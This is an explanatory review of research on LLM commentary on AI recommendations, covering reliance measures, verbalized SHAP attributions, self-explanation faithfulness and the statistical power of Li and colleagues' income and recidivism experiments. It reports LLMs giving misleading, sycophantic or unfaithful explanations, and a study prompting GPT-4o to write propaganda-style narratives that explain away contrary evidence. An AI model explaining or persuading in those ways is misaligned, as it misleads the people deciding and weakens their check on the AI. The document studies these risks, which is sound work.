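# LLM commentary on AI recommendations: does explaining each feature help people rely on AI appropriately?

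## What it means to rely on AI advice appropriately

LLM commentary on AI recommendations is text in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, suggests why another AI model may have recommended a particular decision. Many models that advise people give no reasons, and the person receiving the advice still has to decide whether to follow it. Researchers have begun to test whether a few LLM-written sentences about the case improve that decision.

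Guessing a stranger's income is a recurring task in this research. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave people short profiles and asked whether each person earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile lists gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours. Suppose a profile describes a married 45-year-old man with 13 years of education who works 50 hours a week in sales for a private company, and the recommendation next to it is "above $50,000". The recommendation comes from a random forest, a statistical model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and it is right about 76% of the time. Nothing on the screen shows whether this recommendation is among the roughly 24% that are wrong. The participant makes the final decision to accept or overrule it.

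The recommending model here is the random forest, the AI model whose prediction the person is advised to follow. Each recorded fact about the man is a feature. A participant relies on the model appropriately by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance, as Li and colleagues measure it, is the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows. Underreliance is the share of correct recommendations that a person rejects. The two shares have different denominators, so someone who accepts every recommendation has an underreliance of zero and an overreliance of 100%.

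Discrimination is the share of correct recommendations a person follows minus the share of wrong ones they follow. A person who accepts every recommendation scores zero, and a person who decides by tossing a coin scores zero on average. A person who follows every correct recommendation and no wrong ones scores 1.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) say that a human-AI team has "complementary performance" when it is more accurate than either the person or the AI working alone. This standard is demanding, but they argue that it is the sensible one for accuracy, because if the AI alone would do better than the team, adding the person has made the decisions worse. Law or ethics may still require a human to decide.

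### How reliance turns into accuracy

For a yes/no task, the accuracy of the final decisions follows from three numbers. Let p be the accuracy of the recommending model, U the person's underreliance and O the person's overreliance. The final answer is correct in two situations. Either the model is right and the person follows it, which happens in a share p(1 − U) of all cases, or the model is wrong and the person overrules it, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − O). Accuracy A is the sum:

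A = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O)

The second term applies only when a question has two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one then leaves only the right one. On an exam question with four options, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and pick another wrong option.

An invented participant using the income model, where p = 0.76, rejects 15% of its correct recommendations and follows 60% of its wrong ones. The participant's accuracy is A = 0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.742. If an addition to the screen raises agreement by 5 percentage points on right and wrong advice alike, underreliance falls to 0.10, overreliance rises to 0.65, and A = 0.76 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.35 = 0.768. Accuracy rises by 2.6 percentage points, but discrimination stays at 0.25 (0.85 − 0.60 before the change and 0.90 − 0.65 after it), so the participant is no better at telling which recommendations to doubt.

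The size of this gain depends on how often the model is right. Li and colleagues also used a recidivism task, in which people predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The random forest was right only 62% of the time on that task, and the same participant would go from 0.679 to 0.691. With a model that is right half the time there would be no gain, and with a worse one the extra agreement would do harm.

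A little algebra shows why. Write m for the average of the two following rates, (1 − U) and O, and D for discrimination. The identity becomes

A = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)m + D/2

Better discrimination therefore raises accuracy regardless of the model's quality, while more willingness to follow raises it only to the extent that the model does better than chance. Each unit increase in m adds 2p − 1 to accuracy, which is 0.52 for the income model and 0.24 for the recidivism model.

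*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) divides decisions more finely, into four kinds: correct adherence (following right advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice), corrective overriding (rejecting wrong advice) and detrimental overriding (rejecting right advice). For 1,000 decisions by the invented participant, the split looks like this.

| Model accuracy | Agreement | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding | Detrimental overriding | Correct decisions |
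|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | initial | 646 | 144 | 96 | 114 | 742 |
| 0.76 | 5 points higher | 684 | 156 | 84 | 76 | 768 |
| 0.62 | initial | 527 | 228 | 152 | 93 | 679 |
| 0.62 | 5 points higher | 558 | 247 | 133 | 62 | 691 |
| 0.50 | initial | 425 | 300 | 200 | 75 | 625 |
| 0.50 | 5 points higher | 450 | 325 | 175 | 50 | 625 |

With the income model, the more agreeable participant catches 84 of the model's errors instead of 96, but also wrongly overrides 38 fewer correct recommendations. This raises the team's score to 768, above the model's own score of 760, which the team had not reached before. If the person alone would have scored less than 768, the team now shows complementary performance, even though the participant catches fewer of the model's errors.

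Mishra and colleagues point out that team accuracy can rise because people adopt correct advice more often or because they distinguish it better from incorrect advice, and that accuracy alone cannot show which happened. A bank or a court keeps a human in the process partly to catch the machine's errors, and a screen that raises accuracy by making the human more compliant weakens that check. A study that claims commentary helps therefore needs to report overreliance and underreliance separately, along with the model's accuracy.

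### Why ratings of trust cannot replace these measures

Many studies ask people whether they trust the model or understand its advice, which is easier than measuring reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good of somebody or something, and reliance as an action. Trust influences reliance, but so do the wish to save time, workload and fear of risk, and the relation between trust and reliance is not linear.

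Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behavior, and they give reasons why people's trust in a system may not match how appropriately they rely on it. A person may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without examining its advice. Another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. A simpler problem with the ratings is that a single trust score describes the system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on the individual case. The model may be wrong about the man from sales even if it deserves people's confidence overall.

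In experiments, the explanations people prefer are not always the ones that help them most. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold. Explanations that showed similar examples made them better at noticing the AI's errors, yet they preferred and trusted explanations that stated a rule. In a study by Liu and colleagues, people rated interactive explanations as more useful for predicting recidivism, but their decisions were no more accurate than with static ones. Both results appear in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). Tests of understanding can also mislead. A common one asks people to guess what the model will predict, and Bansal and colleagues warn that success at such a substitute task can lead to the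 wrong conclusion about how people perform on the actual decisions.

Behavioral measures also have a weakness, because participants can agree with the model without using its advice. For example, a participant might never read the recommendations, answer 65% of yes/no questions correctly, and err independently of the AI. This person would agree with 65% of the correct recommendations and 35% of the wrong ones. Their discrimination would be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, which is higher than that of the invented participant above.

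One remedy is to record each person's answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten took this approach and ten used simpler measures, the share of wrong advice that people followed and the share of correct advice that they rejected. The income experiment by Li and colleagues showed the recommendation from the start, so its overreliance figures include mistakes that people would have made unaided. Random assignment reduces much of this problem in comparisons between groups, since chance agreement should be about equally common in each, but the absolute level of overreliance remains hard to interpret.

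### What explanations had achieved before LLM commentary

The idea that explanations would help people judge advice is older than LLMs. The argument was that a person who saw an explanation that made no sense would grow suspicious and look harder at the case. Early results seemed to support this, since people who received recommendations with explanations did better than people who worked alone. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that in each of these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together, so people would have done even better by letting the AI decide. In an earlier version of the income task, for instance, people alone reached 65% accuracy, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 73%.

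Such comparisons also combine the effect of the recommendation with the effect of the reasons for it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) separated them by adding a group that saw the AI's prediction with no explanation. The explanations were rules listing feature values that were enough to determine the prediction. Schemmer and colleagues report the average accuracy of each group. On the income task, people were right 64% of the time on their own, 70% with predictions alone, and 73% with predictions and rules. On the recidivism task, the averages were 63.7%, 63.9% and 60%, in the same order. The study found no significant benefit from explanations. Without the prediction-only group, the whole nine-point improvement on income would have seemed to come from the explanations, although people gained six of those points with the prediction alone.

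Bansal and colleagues then tested explanations under conditions that should have favored them. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct some of the other's errors. The experiment had 1,626 participants and used beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test. The teams achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, as with the agreeable participant in the table.

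The admission-test questions are the closest of these to LLM commentary because their explanations were justifications written by experts. People who saw only the AI's confidence averaged 69.5%, and those who also read the justification for the recommended answer averaged 68.5%, so adding written reasons did not improve scores in this case.

Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled results from nine articles. They expressed each effect as a standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.59 compared with no help, a sizable effect, but by 0.07 compared with AI advice alone (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). They estimated that a further study might find an effect of adding explanations anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could still bring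 real benefit or real harm in particular settings.

They also found that AI advice with explanations beat unaided work by 0.72 on tasks about texts but by only 0.01 on tasks about tables of facts. The two groups of tasks differ in the material people were judging, so the result doesn't show that written explanations help more. A task about a row of census data belongs to the second group even when the explanation is in prose, as do the income and recidivism tasks.

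A larger update, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), has since moved the estimate slightly. It gathered 27 articles and put the added value of explanations over AI advice alone at 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This effect is statistically significant but very small. It was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Older kinds of explanations therefore seem to help a little on average, if at all.

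Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The teams beat people alone by 0.64 on a similar standardized scale but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference, but which partner was better at the task did. Teams tended to beat both partners when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when it was better than people. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and teams 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams 69%, below the AI's 73%.

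Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, which amounts to discrimination. If so, an explanation has to supply some of the knowledge that people who are worse at the task lack, and the usual formats were poorly suited to that. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME assign each feature a number for how much it changed the prediction, and Li and colleagues point out that people struggle to use these numbers without training. Computing them also often requires access to the model's internals, which the person receiving the advice may not have.

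An LLM can comment on an AI recommendation in ordinary sentences, given only the case and the recommendation. Li and colleagues compare it to the second source a doctor or investor consults when a first opinion comes without clear reasons. They hoped its comments would give people a starting point for examining both the recommendation and their own judgment.

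## How an LLM writes commentary on an AI recommendation

To comment on the man from sales, an LLM needs at least his profile and the recommendation "above $50,000". From these alone it can write a case-only justification, which gives reasons why such a recommendation would make sense. If someone with access to the random forest has computed feature attributions, the LLM can also turn those numbers into sentences, which researchers call verbalizing them. If an LLM made the recommendation itself, it can write a self-explanation, an account of its own answer.

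Readers may not be able to tell these texts apart, but the texts differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the prediction.

| Procedure | What the LLM receives | What ties the text to the recommending model |
|---|---|---|
| Case-only justification | The case and the recommendation | Only the recommendation itself |
| Verbalized attribution | The case, the recommendation and computed attributions | The attributions, if they are sound and the LLM words them correctly |
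| Self-explanation | The case, which the LLM also decides | The same LLM produces the answer and the text |

### Justifying a recommendation from the case alone

Li and colleagues used case-only justification for both the income and the recidivism task. Their prompt first assigns GPT-4 the role of a data analyst who has to explain how the features contribute to the AI model's predictions, then gives the name and description of each feature. GPT-4 receives no information about how the forest works, so its account of the contributions is only a guess.

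The next part of the prompt requires GPT-4 to write a "concept" and a case description for every feature. The concept is a general statement of how the feature could support the prediction, and the case description applies that concept to the value in the profile. GPT-4 therefore writes seven such pairs for an income profile and eight for a defendant's profile.

For a person with 10 years of education, GPT-4 gave the concept "Higher education is commonly linked to higher earning potential". In the case description, it wrote that 10 years of schooling was a little short of what well-paid jobs tend to require, so an income above $50,000 was less likely. Participants can check this claim about the labor market against what they know. For a defendant's felony charge, the concept was that felonies often lead to "harsher predictions than misdemeanors". This is a claim about predictions, and GPT-4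 had no evidence of how this forest treated felonies.

The prompt ends with an appeal that Li and colleagues call "emotional stimuli". It describes the work as a study "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice" and as critical to the whole of human society, then requests a thorough analysis with diverse insights. Increasing trust is sensible when a recommendation is correct, but roughly 24% of the income recommendations are wrong. Participants need reasons to doubt those, and the prompt contains no instruction to provide them.

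GPT-4 also gave evidence against some recommendations, although Li and colleagues had asked it only for support. For example, some of its comments on "above $50,000" recommendations said that being divorced, or having fewer years of education than the median, might make a high income less likely. A full set of comments can therefore contain evidence on both sides.

GPT-4 was also less accurate on these tasks than the models it commented on. When Li and colleagues had it predict the answers directly, it was right on 59% of income cases and 56% of recidivism cases, against 76% and 62% for the random forests on the same test data. On a yes/no task, a gap of 17 percentage points means that GPT-4 and the forest gave different answers on at least 17% of the income cases. If the participants' cases were similar, GPT-4 was justifying an answer it would not have given itself in at least one case out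 of six. The comments would not reveal this, because nobody asked GPT-4 whether it agreed with the forest.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer LLM might predict better. The improvement may be small, though, because Li and colleagues attribute the forests' modest accuracy mainly to the difficulty and uncertainty of the tasks.

People can find a justification convincing even when its writer had no access to the model. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, showed people images that a classifier had mislabeled. Participants wrote what might have caused each mistake and then compared their explanation with one from GPT-4. One image showed a lighthouse that the classifier had labeled a missile, and blurring a cloud was enough to change the label. Without this information, GPT-4 attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's elongated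 shape against the sky. With it, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a launch. When GPT-4 had such information, 75.4% of respondents found its explanations at least as convincing as their own, compared with 66.8% when it did not.

### Putting feature attributions into words

Verbalizing starts from numbers, most often from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the share φᵢ of a feature i as a sum over groups S of the other features:

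φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the bars mean the number of features in a set. S stands for each group of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. f(S) is the model's prediction from the values of the features in S, with the remaining features averaged out. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S.

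That change depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could arrive. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. (The exclamation mark denotes a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.)

Suppose an income model uses only education and weekly hours. With neither, it predicts a 25% chance of an income above $50,000. One man's education alone raises this to 45%, his hours alone to 35%, and both together to 65%. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. Education adds 20 percentage points when it comes first (45 − 25) and 30 when it comes after hours (65 − 35), so its attribution is 25 points. Hours add 10 points when they come first and 20 when they come after education, so their attribution is 15. The starting value and the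 attributions add up to the prediction (25 + 25 + 15 = 65), and SHAP guarantees this for any number of features.

Even here, the attributions omit an interaction between features. Education counts for more in this model when the man's hours are also known, and SHAP splits the extra 10 points evenly between the two features. An LLM that receives only "education +25, hours +15" cannot recover that interaction.

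LIME instead fits a simple model that imitates the recommending model on cases close to the one in question, and uses that simple model's weights as the attributions. Li and colleagues used LIME in a later experiment, where one group saw GPT-4's comments in order of the features' LIME importance. This order reflected the forest's behavior, but the wording was still GPT-4's guess.

To produce what they call SHAPstories, Martens and colleagues described the dataset to GPT-4, explained how SHAP works and supplied a table with the value and attribution of every feature. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, based on the features with the largest attributions in either direction. They also told GPT-4 whether the prediction was correct, which a bank still deciding on a loan could not do.

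One SHAPstory concerns an unemployed 27-year-old whom a random forest rated as a poor credit risk. He had duly paid back his existing credits so far, yet the attribution for his credit history was negative, and GPT-4 wrote that the model associated some risk with it. A justification based only on the case would probably have counted the same record in his favor. The attributions gave GPT-4 information about the model that common sense would not have suggested. But sound attributions do not prevent an LLM from misreporting other facts. The same story says the applicant lives in his own house, although the table lists him as a renter, and it calls savings of under 100 German marks "significant".

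Members of the general public found the SHAPstories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists in 77.8%, although five of the data scientists said the stories relied on assumptions that might be wrong. Martens and colleagues then tested understanding by asking 68 lay respondents questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a SHAPstory and sometimes with a SHAP plot.

| Question | Correct or matching answers with stories | With plots |
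|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement corresponds to the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. Stories helped people understand the model's assessment, but made no difference to how often their own credit decisions matched it. Martens and colleagues scored the last question by agreement with the model, so the result cannot show whether either format led to good decisions. Someone who understood the assessment and rightly rejected it would have counted as a mismatch.

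Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) put more effort into checking the text in *Explingo*. Their Narrator, a prompted GPT-4o, receives each feature as a name, a value and a SHAP contribution. For a house with 2,090 square feet of living space and a contribution of 16,382.07, it wrote that the space increases the predicted price by about $16,400. Their Grader uses GPT-4o to score each narrative for completeness, similarity to a preferred style, and accuracy against the SHAP contributions. It also calculates a conciseness score from the word count.

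Zytek and colleagues generated 2,197 narratives across nine datasets and found that improving style reduced accuracy. The simplest prompt, with no sample narratives, scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.47 for style and 0.85 for conciseness. Adding five handwritten samples raised style to 3.64 and conciseness to 3.67 but lowered accuracy to 3.11. The best total score came from combining one handwritten sample with three machine-written ones that had already passed the Grader's checks, which gave an accuracy of 3.80.

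Some of the lost accuracy may come from grading errors. The Grader had agreed with human labels on 96% of the narratives in a validation set, but it later failed a narrative about a mushroom even though the narrative matched its attributions. It also gave every narrative in one malware dataset an accuracy score of zero under the two best settings. Zytek and colleagues suspect that relative terms such as "larger" caused the zero scores, because the Grader had no information about typical file sizes.

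They did not test whether the narratives changed anyone's decisions. Lukassen and colleagues point out that developers of such systems have generally relied on ratings, comprehension surveys and automated grading. In Lukassen and colleagues' own tests, high-quality narratives did not make LLM judges more accurate.

Rewriting an explanation can also lose information that a cruder text keeps. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) explained the answers that three small LLMs gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. They used an attribution method to find the sentence that most influenced each answer, then presented it either in a fixed template stating that the model mainly relied on this sentence or in a fluent version written by GPT-4o-mini. Another LLM used the explanation to predict the small model's answer to a new question about the same passage. The template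 raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while the fluent version raised it by about 2 points.

### When an LLM explains its own answer

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls LLMs' explanations of their own answers "questionably faithful", although self-explanation seems the most promising approach because one system produces both the answer and the reasons. An LLM may give a coherent but misleading rationale because of bias, hallucination or a tendency to please the user, and asking for an explanation may change how the LLM reaches its answer.

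The cause of an LLM's answer is hard to observe, so researchers often test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the LLM will do next. They reason that a faithful account of why a model judged one person to be a high earner should help the observer predict its judgment of a similar person. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 LLMs on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including one for predicting income from census records. The two cases in a pair usually came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features. Five other LLMs predicted the tested LLM's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first answer.

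Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues found values between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behavior. For most models tested, however, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but with the genders swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. On the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when the second person had a different education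 or occupation, both of which strongly affect the answer.

An explanation can also help with prediction just by being sensible. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated LLM that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had a higher NSG in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which supports the idea that LLMs have some information about themselves that other LLMs lack. But the other LLMs' explanations still reached an NSG of 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit was available without access to the model that gave the answer.

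This is somewhat encouraging for case-only justification. However, the outside LLM had independently reached the same answer, whereas GPT-4 often had to justify a random forest's answer that differed from its own. LLMs may also judge a person's income more like one another than like a random forest fitted to census data.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar overlap with the passage questions. Step-by-step reasoning that Llama 3 wrote before answering improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. Much of the improvement came from information about the passage. Explanations that models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. In an earlier experiment on general-knowledge questions, however, explanations helped LLM judges about equally whether they were written before or after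 the answer. The study also included human participants, and explanations made their predictions more accurate too.

These results concern an LLM explaining its own output. In the study by Li and colleagues, a random forest made the recommendation, so even a perfectly faithful account of GPT-4's reasoning would not have shown participants why the forest predicted "above $50,000".

### Whether a comment has to be faithful

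Li and colleagues accept that their comments may not match the forest's reasons. They think this is often harmless, because they use the comments to make people reflect. A remark about education can draw attention to a relevant fact and lead someone to reconsider the case, even if the forest gave education little weight. They add that many lines of reasoning can lead to the same recommendation, and that the "true" one may not be well defined. Established attribution methods also have limited accuracy and can give different explanations for the same decision of the same model.

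They also suggest that the quality of the reasoning could be informative. If GPT-4's best case for "above $50,000" looks strained, the recommendation may be wrong. This works only if GPT-4 writes noticeably weaker comments for wrong recommendations than for right ones. A capable writer can find something to say for either answer about a 45-year-old in sales, and equally persuasive comments would not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The remarks that pointed against a recommendation suggest that GPT-4 did not treat every fact as support for it, but they do not establish whether such remarks appeared where the forest was wrong.

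The main objection, which Li and colleagues raise themselves, is that the comments could give people a false picture of the model, "sugarcoat" a wrong recommendation or hide a bias. For example, the recidivism profiles include race. Suppose a random forest rated a defendant as high-risk largely because of race, while GPT-4, which had not been given the attributions, wrote persuasively about prior crimes. The person deciding would see an acceptable reason that was not the main basis for the recommendation. A comment that described the attributions could reveal the problem, but only if race ranked high enough to be included.

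Li and colleagues recommend showing the real reasons where they are available. Otherwise, they propose warning people that the commentary may not match those reasons and showing them interpretations from several LLMs. Differences between the interpretations would at least show that none of them is certain. Agreement would prove less, since LLMs without access to the forest could all make the same reasonable guess.

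How much a comment's faithfulness matters depends on what the comment is for. A participant judging one person's income can use a true and relevant remark about education regardless of how the forest used that fact. An auditor checking a model for racial bias, a developer looking for the cause of an error, and a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change all need to know what affected the model's predictions. Advice to save more won't help the applicant if the model rejected him because of his account status.

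Even for a single decision, a participant may need to know how much the forest relied on a particular feature. Suppose the record lists the man from sales as working 50 hours a week, but the participant knows that he works 30. Whether the recommendation still deserves any weight depends on how much the forest relied on those hours, and the participant can't learn that from a comment that describes only the case.

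## What happened when people were shown comments on every feature

Li and colleagues first tried the simplest way of using GPT-4's comments, showing them on the screen next to the forest's recommendation. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each person to the income task or the recidivism task.

Participants answered questions about their background and their knowledge of AI, then read a tutorial. They judged five practice cases without recommendations or comments, and saw the correct answer after each one. From this practice they could learn something about who earns more than $50,000 or who reoffends, but not how often the forest is right. They then judged 15 real cases with the forest's recommendation, under one of three conditions.

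| Condition | What people saw besides the case and the recommendation | Income group | Recidivism group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commentary | Nothing | 41 | 49 |
| One at a time | Comments on single features, in random order | 45 | 40 |
| All at once | The comments on all seven or eight features together | 48 | 61 |

These numbers leave out people who failed either of two attention checks.

People in the one-at-a-time condition first saw only the case and the recommendation. They then learned that an LLM had analyzed how the features might have contributed to the recommendation, and saw its comment on a feature picked at random. They had to respond to each comment by clicking "agree" or "disagree". They could make their decision after a minimum number of comments, which varied at random from one to three across cases, or continue. A participant judging the man from sales might have read about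 his work type and nothing about his occupation or education. But people tended to read more than the minimum. When Li and colleagues used this condition again in a later experiment, participants went through an average of 4.9 of the seven income comments and 4.7 of the eight recidivism comments.

Each participant earned $1.20. Those who got more than 85% of their decisions right, meaning at least 13 of 15, also entered a raffle for a $1 bonus. A person who copied every recommendation would reach 13 about a quarter of the time on the income task, but only about 4% of the time on the recidivism task, where the forest is less accurate. The bonus thus gave people judging defendants little incentive unless they could do much better than the forest.

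The median participant took about 8 minutes for everything, including the survey and the tutorial, which leaves at most 24 seconds for each of the 20 cases. The comment on education that Li and colleagues print as an example has 34 words, and seven comments of that length would take about a minute to read. The median covers all conditions, and people with more to read may have taken longer, but many in the all-at-once condition probably skimmed. So the experiment tests the effect of having commentary available, which may differ from the effect of reading it all. A bank that added such comments to its loan officers' screens couldn't be sure the officers would read them either.

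Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly across the three conditions on either task. Li and colleagues concluded that people need help finding the useful comments, so they built the selection algorithm they tested next.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The comparison used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ more than the variation among individuals would lead one to expect. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing gaps at least this large if the commentary had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A higher value means that chance could plausibly have produced the gaps, but the commentary may still have had an effect, because a small experiment can miss a real one.

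Overreliance is especially hard to measure with 15 cases, because only the cases the forest gets wrong count. On average, a participant sees 3.6 wrong recommendations on the income task (24% of 15) and 5.7 on the recidivism task (38% of 15). Someone who sees four can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Suppose a person tends to follow 60% of wrong recommendations. With 3.6 of them, chance alone would make this person's score vary with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 3.6), so the same person could easily score 35% or 85%.

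Averaging over a group removes much of this noise. A standard formula gives the smallest true difference between two groups that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation of individual scores. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 0.05 threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% chance.

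Li and colleagues plot their group averages but don't list the standard deviations, so the standard deviation here has to be estimated from a similar study. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a study of 121 Prolific participants, overreliance without explanations had a standard deviation of 26.2 points. The value for the income task is probably higher, because luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 26 points there and people also differ in how readily they take advice. The table below uses both 26 and 30. Its figures are rough calculations from the group sizes, not results that Li and colleagues reported.

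| Comparison with the no-commentary group | Detectable change in overreliance if s = 26 | If s = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one at a time | 16 points | 18 points |
| Income, all at once | 15 points | 18 points |
| Recidivism, one at a time | 16 points | 18 points |
| Recidivism, all at once | 14 points | 16 points |

A smaller effect could still matter. In the 2022 study, overreliance averaged 62.0% without explanations and 70.9% when the explanations were predicted outcomes, a difference of about 9 points. If showing all the comments at once had raised overreliance on the income task by that much, a direct comparison with the no-commentary group would have been statistically significant only a little more than a third of the time, even with the lower value of s.

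The experiment is evidence against a large effect, because a drop in overreliance from 60% to 30% would almost certainly have shown up. Both tasks gave the same result with different participants, which makes this evidence somewhat stronger. An analysis that averaged the effect over the two tasks could have detected a change of about 10 percentage points, but Li and colleagues tested each task separately.

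Other researchers have calculated in advance how many participants they needed. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju calculated 244 for *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), and He, Bharos and Gadiraju calculated 230 for *To Err Is AI!* (2024). Both teams wanted an 80% chance of detecting a "moderate" effect, defined as f = 0.25, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

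Li and colleagues' samples of 134 and 150 were smaller than these, but their design also needed fewer participants. The other two studies had four conditions instead of three, and they used stricter significance thresholds (0.0125 and 0.017) because they tested several hypotheses. With three equal groups and the ordinary threshold of 0.05, detecting a moderate effect requires about 159 participants, which is not far above either of Li and colleagues' samples.

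An effect too small to count as moderate in this sense can still be useful. If both forms of commentary changed overreliance by the same amount, f = 0.25 would correspond to a change of about 14 points, again with s = 26. The average effect in Haag's review of earlier explanations was only 0.09 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. If LLM commentary helps about as much as older kinds of explanation, an experiment with 40 to 60 people per group had little chance of showing it.

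Accuracy is less noisy because it uses all 15 cases, but it changes little when people handle the AI's errors better. On the income task, a 15-point fall in overreliance would raise accuracy by only 3.6 points, because 24% of the recommendations are wrong. The smallest detectable difference in accuracy between two groups on that task was about 7 points, assuming that individuals' accuracy varied only by chance.

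For these reasons, a nonsignificant result doesn't show that commentary had no effect. Even if the no-commentary and all-at-once income groups had both averaged exactly 60% overreliance, with s = 26 the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +11 points. Showing that commentary makes practically no difference would require an interval narrow enough to exclude every change that a bank or a court would care about.

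### Neutral and persuasive narratives

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more people, 320 Prolific participants, and more cases per person. The model making the recommendations was also an LLM, GPT-4o. Half of the participants used census data to judge whether people's incomes were above $108,000, a threshold adjusted for inflation. The other half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, using 12 facts such as study time, absences and the parents' education.

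On each task, 40 people saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Three more groups of 40 also saw a narrative GPT-4o generated to support it. Every prompt gave GPT-4o the facts of the case and asked it to state its answer first and then explain it. The neutral prompt specified no style, the mildly persuasive prompt requested a brief explanation in "a persuasive style", and the extreme prompt requested one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Marusich and colleagues chose such a blunt instruction for the extreme version because they wanted the strongest possible effect in a first study.

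One student in the data had parents who both finished high school but went no further. The mildly persuasive narrative described this as an obstacle the student was overcoming by aiming for university. The extreme version described the same fact as evidence of "a family background that values education".

In one census case, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old executive earned more than $108,000, although she worked only 28 hours a week. Her short hours were the main reason to doubt the prediction, and all three narratives gave readers a reason to discount them. The neutral narrative acknowledged the hours but added that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The mildly persuasive one suggested that the hours could imply a high hourly wage, and the extreme one called them "a strategic choice".

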